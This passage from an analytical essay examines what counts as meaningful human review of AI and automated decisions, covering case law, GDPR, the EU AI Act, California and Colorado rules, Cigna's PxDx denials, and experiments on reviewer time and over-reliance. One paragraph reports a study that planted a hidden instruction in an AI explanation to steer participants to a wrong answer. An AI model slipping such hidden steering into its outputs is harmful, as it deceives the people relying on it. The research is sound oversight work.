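In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for the agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents sued, claiming that he had set the fees without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the law did not allow this. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," meaning that the official who made the decision had to consider the evidence himself. Subordinates could still collect, sift and analyse it for him.

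The case went back to the trial court, where the Secretary, Henry Wallace, testified. He had not attended the oral argument, but he had dipped into the bulky record now and then "to get its drift," read the agents' briefs at home and talked to his officials. When the case returned in 1938, the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether that was enough, because it was not a court's function to "probe the mental processes" of the Secretary. It struck down the order instead because the agents had never had a fair chance to answer the government's case. In 1941 it added that nobody should have questioned Wallace about his reasoning. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allowed such questions mainly where officials had made no formal findings or there was a strong showing of bad faith.

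The first *Morgan* ruling requires something close to independent judgment from officials, but the later rulings exclude the most direct evidence of whether an official met that duty. Trans Union's shareholders could ask directors under oath what they had known about the price. But someone challenging an official's order usually has only the written record, which can look complete whether or not the official considered any of it.

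British courts addressed the problem by asking what information an official has to gather. In 1976, voters in Tameside elected a Conservative council that wanted to keep the selective grammar schools its Labour predecessor had planned to abolish. The education secretary ordered the council to carry out the Labour plan, arguing that it was unreasonable to change it so late. The House of Lords ruled against him in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977). Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" needed to answer it.

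This is much like Horsey's complaint that nobody on Trans Union's board asked Romans what his figures meant. The duty to inquire is also easy to meet. In 2014 the High Court applied it to a dispute over where to rebury Richard III. The court held that the public body decides how far to inquire, and that judges intervene only if no reasonable body could have been satisfied with the inquiry. An official who gathers everything relevant and then approves whatever he is given has met the duty.

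### Token involvement under European law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific legislation. The word "solely" gives companies a motive to add a person to the process, because the article doesn't cover decisions that a human really makes.

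The EU's data protection regulators wrote in guidelines revised in 2018 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement." If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture." The person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

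"Actual influence on the result" is closer to the definition of independent judgment than anything in *Van Gorkom*, because an approver whose verdict never depends on the file has no such influence. This influence is hard to prove or disprove, and courts have tended to look for signs of it in an organisation's practice. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic role in deactivating drivers it accused of fraud.

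The Court of Justice of the European Union went further that December, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. A woman who had been refused a loan had asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it calculated her score, which predicted whether she would repay her debts. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied the score and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The EU court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would have no effective protection, because SCHUFA would deny deciding anything and the bank could not explain the score.

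So a bank employee's signature on the refusal does not necessarily make the decision a human one. But the court relied on how closely refusals followed scores, and careful review can produce the same pattern. If nearly everyone with a very low score really is a bad risk, a loan officer who checks each application will refuse nearly all of them, just as the pharmacist approved two hundred correct doses.

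Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies may now make most significant decisions this way, provided they tell the people affected, let them comment on and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

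The new articles barely define meaningful involvement. Anyone assessing it must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had given more practical advice under the old law. It warned that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The organisation therefore needs evidence of that assessment beyond the reviewers' agreement.

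### The EU's AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

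These duties have not started. Under a July 2026 amendment, they begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products EU safety law already covers.

An approver can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it, and Article 14 sets no maximum rate of over-reliance. Its requirement for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a watchlist, is more specific. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If each would catch 60% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). The gain is smaller if both tend to defer to the system when it shows a confident match.

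### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology take effect on January 1, 2027. They apply only to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision "without human involvement." Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out the test for that involvement. A human reviewer must:

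1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the reviewer meets all of these conditions, the rules do not apply to the system, and the business need not give people notice before using it or let them opt out. The second condition, "review and analyse", is the most important because it is the only one that describes what the reviewer does with a particular case. She has the required knowledge and authority before any case arrives. The definition does not require her to form a view before she sees the output.

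Small firms may also be exempt, because the rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or data on 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado's law has no such exemption.

### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Delaware judges presume that directors were informed, and shareholders must show otherwise. Colorado does roughly the reverse. If a recruiter saw an AI system's score for a candidate, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision, and the employer must produce evidence that it did not.

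The presumption comes from rules under Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 and replaces a 2024 law that the state never implemented. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people in areas such as employment, lending, housing and insurance. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and affects the outcome. Tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or draft material for human review are exempt, so an AI summary can fall outside the law even when it is most of what the approver reads.

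The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public in August to choose between a stricter and a looser reading of material influence. Both readings presumed influence when an output concerned the person, the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding, and the decision was consistent with it. They differed in what an organisation could offer as rebuttal:

- **Stricter reading:** the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before the output was available, never saw the output, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade average. Other persuasive evidence of independent judgment also counted.
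- **Looser reading:** the decision-maker analysed substantial information apart from the output, reached a decision consistent with that information, understood the subject, and had the authority to decide on the basis of that analysis.

The law firm blog Byte Back (2026) judged that companies would find the looser reading easier to satisfy. The department adopted that reading in its October draft, according to Crenshaw (2026), who welcomed the choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The stricter list was better for detecting a rubber stamp, because a judgment recorded in advance shows what the approver would have concluded without the output, while analysing other information shows only that she had the means to reach her own conclusion.

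The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the text and confirms the presumption. An output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it is a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer, meaning the organisation using the tool, reviewed it before or during the decision. To rebut this, an employer can show that the person deciding:

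- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so;
- had the authority to conduct that review;
- had expertise in the subject.

A decision that went against the output is also evidence for the employer.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The state still presumes that the score materially influenced the decision, because the manager saw it while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the review. An employer whose manager simply picks the highest-ranked candidate, and considers no other information, cannot rebut it.

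### Whether the presumption finds the right people

Crenshaw mainly objected that the October draft confused correlation with causation. The presumption would apply to a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as an accurate tool, so Crenshaw argued that the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it." The objection is logically correct, and the presumption would also apply to the careful pharmacist.

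But a presumption only determines who has to provide evidence, and the employer can do that much more easily than a rejected candidate who never sees the file. The pharmacist's hospital could show her qualifications and the patient data she checked. The adopted wording, as Staney describes it, also seems to have dropped the condition that the decision match the output. This removes the feature Crenshaw disliked but widens the presumption, since seeing the score is now enough to trigger it.

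A more serious problem is that some rubber-stamped decisions would meet the standard for rebuttal. The claims reviewer who studies every file and then always approves the system's recommendation has looked at substantial information, with enough time, authority and expertise, so her insurer would have a good chance of rebutting the presumption. The state could argue that her analysis is not independent because she always abandons it, but it would need evidence that she had disagreed with the system, and she never recorded her disagreements. If the insurer succeeds, the claimants lose the notice and the right to human review that the law would otherwise give them.

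Consumer advocates had a broader version of this concern. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, its lawyer Kara Williams testified in October that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

Failing to rebut the presumption is not a violation, but it means the law applies, so a rejected candidate must receive an explanation within 30 days, including what part the tool played. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* also required these explanations to describe the role of any human reviewers. Its sample wording for a scholarship decision included "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision." That statement would be true of a careful reviewer, but a college would probably also use it when the reviewer had been careless.

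The candidate can also ask for a person to review the decision. Crenshaw says the statute requires a trained reviewer with authority to override it. The adopted rules give the employer 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to finish the review, and Staney quotes a provision that AI "may not assist" in it. This keeps a system from influencing the reviewer a second time, although the reviewer already knows the decision the candidate wants changed. The right applies only to the extent commercially reasonable, and PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules set out when companies can decline.

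A court may not test any of this for some time. Staney notes that the rules have been adopted but are not yet final, that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that companies have 60 days to correct a violation. A court order has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI filed that suit in April against the earlier law.

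### The markers compared

| Law | Time | Access to information | Competence | Authority | Independence from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware duty of care | One circumstance among several | All material information reasonably available | Only that of advisers | Taken for granted | No |
| *Morgan* | No | Must consider the evidence; staff may sift it | No | The official who decides must weigh it | Required, but courts rarely inquire |
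| *Tameside* | No | Reasonable steps to obtain relevant information | No | Taken for granted | No |
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | No | All relevant data | Yes | To change the decision | Actual influence on the result |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Extent of profiling is relevant |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | The system's capacities and limits | Competence and training | To disregard or reverse the output | Awareness of automation bias |
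| California | No | The output and other relevant information | Must know how to interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | Must analyse, but may see the output first |
| Colorado (rebuttal evidence) | Time reasonably necessary | Substantial information other than the output | Expertise in the subject | To conduct an independent review | Independent review or analysis |

Corporate law offers little guidance on the last three columns. Delaware judges define directors' independence as freedom from conflicts of interest. They do not require directors to be experts in the business they are buying or selling, and they usually don't need to ask whether a board had the authority to refuse a merger. A claims reviewer whose manager queries every override may lack that authority in practice, and it takes experiments and field data to determine how much this affects her judgment.

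Colorado's is the only one of the AI rules that expressly mentions time, a prominent fact in *Van Gorkom*. It requires the time reasonably necessary but doesn't set a number of minutes. Plaintiffs allege that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed off on denials in seconds, a practice that would raise doubts under this standard.

None of these laws requires an organisation to show that its approvers catch errors. The SCHUFA judgment and the British regulator's warning come closest because they address how often people and systems agree, but that is evidence about the override rate, not the catch rate. The AI Act does require developers to test high-risk systems for accuracy, and Colorado's August draft asked developers to explain how to monitor their tools, where appropriate by analysing aggregate data. Both provisions concern the system's performance. An insurer could comply with them, and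 produce every kind of evidence in Colorado's row of the table, for a reviewer who has never rejected a wrong recommendation.

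## Time spent and the number of cases

Colorado's rules include a test of whether an approver had the time reasonably necessary for a review, so someone has to estimate that time. The estimate can expose a rubber stamp, because people can't weigh evidence they had no time to read. However, experiments on people who receive AI advice give little support for treating every extra minute as a sign of better judgment.

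### How little time is too little

Adults read ordinary prose at roughly 250 words a minute, so a 1,000-word file takes about four minutes. Someone who approves a recommendation thirty seconds after opening the file has read about 125 words. If the evidence against the recommendation could be anywhere in the file, she will usually have missed it.

A fair minimum for a review is the time a fast, competent reader needs to reach the evidence that could change the verdict. For some 1,000-word files, four minutes is too long. An experienced reviewer may know that the deciding lab result is always on the first page, and she can find it in seconds. Where the evidence is a single number, the minimum may be so low that hardly anyone takes less time.

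A floor is useful even if the organisation knows only the average time. If approvals take *t* seconds on average and a proper review takes at least *f* seconds, then

share of cases properly reviewed ≤ *t* / *f*

If reading a file takes at least four minutes and an approver averages one minute per file, the approver can have fully read at most a quarter of the files, and only by spending no time on the rest. The caseload gives a similar limit, even without a log of time spent. A reviewer can read at most 120 of these files in an eight-hour day, so one who receives 300 a day can read at most 40% of them.

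### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute about approval times concerns the health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), which compares claims with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for particular diagnoses. When a claim doesn't match, the software sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims, who signs the denial.

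According to internal documents, these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read five words in 1.2 seconds. How strongly that counts against the doctors depends on what they had to do. The required times in this table are illustrative.

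| What the doctor has to do | Time needed | Largest share of claims that could have received it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two codes with a rule she knows by heart | 1 second | All |
| Read a 125-word summary | 30 seconds | 4% |
| Read a 1,000-word patient file | 4 minutes | 0.5% |

Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. It said its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. It also argued that PxDx speeds up payment of claims that do match. Maya Miller, a reporter on the story, agreed in an interview with PBS that the system approves some claims automatically, but said the 300,000 were claims it had not approved.

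PxDx is a list of accepted pairings, not a model that learns from data. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is even an "algorithm." The doctor is still in the same position as someone approving an AI system's output, because software proposes the denial and a person signs it.

The story also gives a figure that doesn't depend on the disputed average. According to a company scorecard, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If that doctor had done nothing else for eight hours a day over 40 days, they would have had 9.5 seconds for each claim, enough time to read about forty words. Cigna did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

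Nine seconds may be enough for a doctor to compare codes, but software can do that too, so a doctor who only repeats the comparison adds little. Deciding whether a patient needed a test usually takes more information than the codes. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, although the test had confirmed that he was deficient. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then reviewed his medical record and found the test necessary. Former employees said that medical directors using PxDx did not see patient records, so more time with the same screen might not have helped the first doctor.

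Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and on March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of their case go ahead (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors used the system. Drozd rejected that reading, which he said would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." He dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three plaintiffs whose claims, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx.

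At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible, so Drozd made no finding about how long anyone spent. His reasoning doesn't require one, because a doctor who looked at each denial for five minutes and then pressed the same button, without forming any view of the patient's needs, would also have broken the plan's promise.

The case is still unresolved. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by October 29, with Cigna's opposition due in January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027.

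### Whether slower answers are better answers

As far as the public record shows, nobody at Cigna measured whether the doctors who took longer caught more mistakes. Laboratory studies can measure this because the researchers know the right answers.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 283 people's predictions of whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students from data such as grades and tuition debts. Participants answered once alone, then saw an AI system's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and answered again.

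| Time taken for the answer | First answers that were right | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 64.6% | 66.8% |

The fastest final answers were the most accurate. Participants took only about half as long over the final answer when the AI agreed with their first one, and an answer that two sources agree on is more likely to be right. Quick answers would therefore be more accurate than slow ones even if thinking longer didn't reduce accuracy.

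A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Participants' first answers were right 65.5% of the time and the AI's suggestions 73% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, participants would be right in about 84% of the cases where they agreed with it. When they disagreed, they switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. On those figures, only about 55% of their final answers after a disagreement would be right. The same calculation gives an overall accuracy of 71.6%, close to the 72.3% that participants achieved, so the assumption is roughly right.

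In this experiment, someone who accepted every suggestion without looking would have finished quickly and scored 73%, slightly better than the participants did.

As a test, some participants were also shown an explanation containing a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of them missed it. Spillner and colleagues later concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well. They had also placed it in the easiest task, where everyone's first answer matched the AI's suggestion. The result is poor evidence that the participants were careless, but it suggests that people seldom read an explanation closely when they already agree with its conclusion. An approver who has made the same mistake as the AI system is therefore unlikely to find it by reading the explanation.

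Reading for longer could even make people easier to persuade. Participants who got a written explanation took about four times as long over their final answer as those who got none. Among participants without experience of AI, those with written explanations switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3% of the time) as when it was right (76.7%).

### Effort under higher stakes

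Perhaps those participants had too little reason to care. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) tested whether people use AI advice more carefully when mistakes have worse consequences. The analysis covered 52 participants, who diagnosed an invented bone disease in images of virtual creatures. They worked first alone and then with an AI system that was wrong about 12 of the 40 images. One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a bonus of £1.50, while the other read that it was life-threatening and had £4.50 at risk.

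The high-stakes group took longer with the AI's help, as Johnson expected. He had also expected them to accept fewer wrong diagnoses, but they accepted more, and their overall accuracy was no better.

Johnson then looked at cases where the participant's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. In the low-stakes group, one standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds that a participant who had been right would reject the AI's wrong advice. It also multiplied the odds of rejecting correct advice by about 1.7, so some of the apparent benefit was a general reluctance to change one's mind.

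Under high stakes, the association between time spent and resisting wrong advice almost disappeared. Multiplying the two estimated odds ratios, 3.09 for time and 0.32 for the change under high stakes, gives about 1, which means no relationship. Johnson says participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but his estimates are more consistent with the association disappearing than reversing. With so few participants, the true effect could be much larger or smaller. Johnson suggests that people who were unsure of a difficult diagnosis may have deferred to the AI under pressure, partly to share the responsibility.

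A long review of an important case does not necessarily mean that the approval was informed, because a worried approver may spend ten minutes looking for a reason to trust the system.

### Extra time on advice from a language model

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) recruited 400 people to answer questions alone and then again with advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. One group saw ordinary advice, and each of the other groups saw a version designed to make people think. The researchers chose good and bad advice deliberately, so the results measure how people handle advice, not how often the model is wrong.

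The table shows the results for logical reasoning questions from a law school entrance test, counting only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Difference | Time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44% | 34% | 10 points | Baseline |
| With a reminder to verify it | 56% | 29% | 27 points | Close to baseline |
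| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 14 points | Longer |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 63% | 42% | 21 points | Longest |

The one-sentence reminder improved judgment most and added the least time, so an organisation that ranked the designs by time spent would have put the best one near the bottom. The slower versions made people reject more wrong advice but also more correct advice. These comparisons are between groups that read different things, so they don't show how another minute would affect a particular person. The reminder's advantage did not carry over to a second task, in which participants estimated the number of beans in a jar.

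### Hard cases take longer

In all of these studies, it is difficult to separate the effect of time from the reason the reviewer took it. Hard cases take longer and produce more mistakes, so a log can show that slow reviews are less accurate even if every reviewer would have done worse by hurrying.

Suppose a claims reviewer spends 30 seconds on each easy file and catches 90% of the errors, but spends five minutes on each hard file and catches 50%. In the log, her long reviews look much worse than her short ones. Yet if her manager limited her to 30 seconds on hard files, she might catch only 20% of their errors.

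Conscientious reviewers may be both slower and better, which would bias the result the other way and make time look more useful than it is. Johnson's analysis adjusted for some images being harder and some participants being more inclined to trust the AI. That adjustment can't remove the effect of someone being slow on a particular image because they are unsure about it.

Random assignment can show how a time limit affects review. An organisation would give comparable reviewers the same files, including some with known errors, and randomly assign each reviewer a tight or generous time limit. Because the files would be equally hard for both groups, any difference in the share of errors caught or recommendations wrongly rejected would come from the limit.

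In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had 316 people solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Half the participants saw countdown timers. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time and a poorer or wrong one the rest of the time.

When the recommendation appeared together with the puzzle (the AI-before condition), the timers cut the average time per puzzle from 76 to 41 seconds. Over-reliance, which the researchers defined as giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or not the best, rose from 41% to 59%. The average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, so a manager who tracked overall performance might not have noticed that people were checking less.

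This is good evidence that hurrying people can make their judgment worse. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the amount of time itself, because a countdown also adds stress, and nobody tested whether participants who already had enough time would have benefited from more.

### Time pressure does not always have the same effect

Swaroop and colleagues found a smaller rise in over-reliance, from 36% to 44%, when participants recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's. They also cite work by Cao and others in which people usually relied less on the AI's advice when they had less time to reconsider after seeing it. One possible explanation is that people in a hurry tend to keep the answer they started with, whether it was the AI's or their own.

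Time pressure affects professionals too, though it doesn't always lead them to make more mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants did this first on their own and, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

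The researchers counted how often wrong AI advice turned a correct assessment into a wrong one. They treated an assessment as correct if the estimate fell on the right side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing. Wrong advice had this effect in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) without the countdown and in 19 of 280 with it. Because the 280 include assessments where the AI was right, this percentage is lower than the rate at which the pathologists accepted wrong advice.

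The countdown did seem to make the mistakes larger. In the overturned cases, the average distance from the true percentage grew from 19 to 28 points. Counting wrong decisions would not have shown this difference, but it is tentative because there were only 19 overturned cases with the countdown and 19 without it. Across all the images, the pathologists also moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were short of time.

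Across all images, the pathologists' average error was still lower with the AI and the countdown (12.2 points) than when they worked alone without a time limit (13.6 points). An approver can be faster and more accurate on average while being more vulnerable to the system's worst mistakes.

In the AI ECHO INSIGHT trial, reported in November 2026, AI drafts cut reading time without making the reports worse. A draft can save writing time, so a shorter reading doesn't necessarily mean less checking. The trial is a strong reason not to treat every drop in reading time as a drop in quality. But if nearly all the drafts are sound, someone who signs them without reading them will also produce good reports. Researchers would have to look at what happened when a draft was wrong to find out whether the faster readers were still using their own judgment.

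### Caseload and fatigue

Approvers seldom choose their own pace. Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown, so their experiment, which used a countdown for each image, may not reflect how pathologists behave on a busy day. Pressure from a queue lasts all day. Fatigue also builds up over a long session, and a reviewer's catch rate can fall even if she spends the same time on each case.

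At Cigna, medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. The company also had a financial reason to favour speed. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 a claim, less than the cost of an ordinary review, so if those figures are right, the denials would save money only if reviewers spent little time on each claim.

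In a case like this, a short review time is better evidence about the organisation than about the doctor, because a more careful doctor with the same queue would change little. The number of cases assigned to each approver is therefore worth checking before any individual's log. It is also harder to manipulate, since leaving a file open on the screen lengthens the logged review time but does not reduce the queue.

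Reducing the caseload may not be enough to restore careful reviews, at least at first. In another experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Participants who had worked under a timer kept working fast after it disappeared. The effect lasted minutes in a laboratory, and nobody knows how long it would last among reviewers who had spent years working to a quota.

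### What a log of minutes can prove

Logged time usually overstates attention, because the clock keeps running while the approver answers a message or looks out of the window. Very short times are therefore more informative than long ones. If the decisive evidence took at least two minutes to find and the file was open for ten seconds, the approver did not find it in that time. If the file was open for twenty minutes, she may still have been away from her desk for most of them.

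The main exception is work that the log doesn't cover. A reviewer may read fifty files on paper, decide each one and then enter all fifty approvals in a minute. Anyone drawing a conclusion from a short logged time needs to know whether the reviewer could have examined the evidence elsewhere.

A review time above the floor is very weak evidence of judgment. Trans Union's directors spent two hours, which was long enough to ask where the $55 price came from, but none of them did. Making reviewers wait before they can click "approve" would mostly hide the suspiciously short times.

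How an approver's time varies between cases may be more informative than her average time. If she spends twenty seconds on both a routine renewal and a denial with half the records missing, she probably hasn't noticed the difference. If she slows down for the denial, she may have seen that something is wrong, but she still has to act on it. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Levy and others in which people annotating clinical notes spent longer on cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, but were still less accurate on them than on cases where it was right.

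## The materials the approver saw

Software that times an approver can usually also record which documents she opened. Under Colorado's and California's rules, it matters whether the person deciding analysed information besides the AI system's output. Trans Union's directors would fail any such test, because they had no papers on the sale that anyone had time to study. Passing such a test shows much less than failing it, since a thick file may contain nothing that could change the approver's mind.

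### What a file can contain

Suppose an AI system recommends that an insurer refuse to pay for a blood test. The reviewer's file could contain four kinds of material, each of which can reveal different errors.

| Material | Example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying record | The doctor's notes and earlier lab results | Facts the system misread or overlooked |
| The AI's summary of the record | Half a page on the patient's history | Only errors that show in what the system chose to include |
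| The AI's explanation of its recommendation | "No earlier deficiency, so the test was unnecessary" | Poor reasoning, or a claim that the record contradicts |
| Evidence the AI did not produce | A call to the doctor's office | Errors in the record itself |

Leaving aside lucky guesses and what she already knows, an approver can't catch more errors than her materials reveal:

catch rate ≤ share of wrong recommendations that the materials contradict

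Suppose 50 of an AI's recommendations are wrong. The patients' records contradict 40 of them, but the AI's summaries contradict only 10, because the system that misread the records also wrote the summaries. An approver who read the records without error could catch 80% of the wrong recommendations, while one given only the summaries could catch 20%. A log of opened files would not reveal this difference, because both approvers would have opened everything they received.

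An approver may leave a document unopened, open it without reading it, or read it without letting it affect her verdict. Software can log what the organisation supplied and what she opened, and scrolling and eye movements give some indication of what she read. But no log of a single case can show that she used a document. Testing this requires giving comparable reviewers the same recommendation, some with a document that supports it and others with one that contradicts it. If both groups reject the recommendation equally often, they did not use the document, however often they opened it.

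### How often people open the sources

People seldom open the links in AI answers. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but the students hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Most of the chatbots still got satisfaction ratings above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, and cursor movements are an imperfect measure of attention, but other experiments have found similar behaviour. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite one in which people opened at least one linked source 22–28% of the time, and another, on health questions, in which they did so about 7% of the time.

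Some people look for evidence outside the AI's output. A respondent to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) described searching Google for "reputable sources that echo what AI is saying." The AI did not produce these sources, but someone who looks only for agreement may stop at the first source that agrees. Another respondent felt that having to check the results "seems to defeat the purpose of AI."

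Warren and colleagues made the sources much easier to reach. Their 208 participants each assessed eight AI verdicts on factual claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could open two evidence documents in the same window before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research. This time 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants still used the wrong verdicts 36% of the time and the right ones 73% of the time.

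Some participants opened all the evidence and still accepted wrong verdicts. The figures above don't show this on their own, because the 36% of participants who skipped a document could account for all the mistakes. But in the group that saw no written explanation, 83% opened everything, and the group as a whole accepted 35.5% of the wrong verdicts it saw. Even if the other 17% had accepted every wrong verdict, those who opened everything must have accepted at least 22% of theirs ((35.5 − 17) / 83).

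In the two groups with written explanations, only 55% and 57% of people opened every document, but they did not use the AI's verdicts significantly more often than the other groups, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. People who opened more documents therefore did not catch more errors, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and made up for the ones people skipped. A better test would compare how often the same person catches errors with and without opening the source, but such comparisons are hard to find.

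### Opened by everyone, with different results

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the material itself. In the study, 162 people checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife research. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three paragraphs picked by a search algorithm, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The researchers excluded a participant's results for any article where the participant had opened the material for no answers or too few, so a log of opened documents would look much the same for all three groups.

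| Material | Average time per correct verdict | Correct verdicts | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

The last two columns are estimates derived from the difference between acceptance and accuracy. Because 70% of the answers were right, that difference equals 0.6*w* − 0.3, where *w* is the share of wrong answers that participants accepted.

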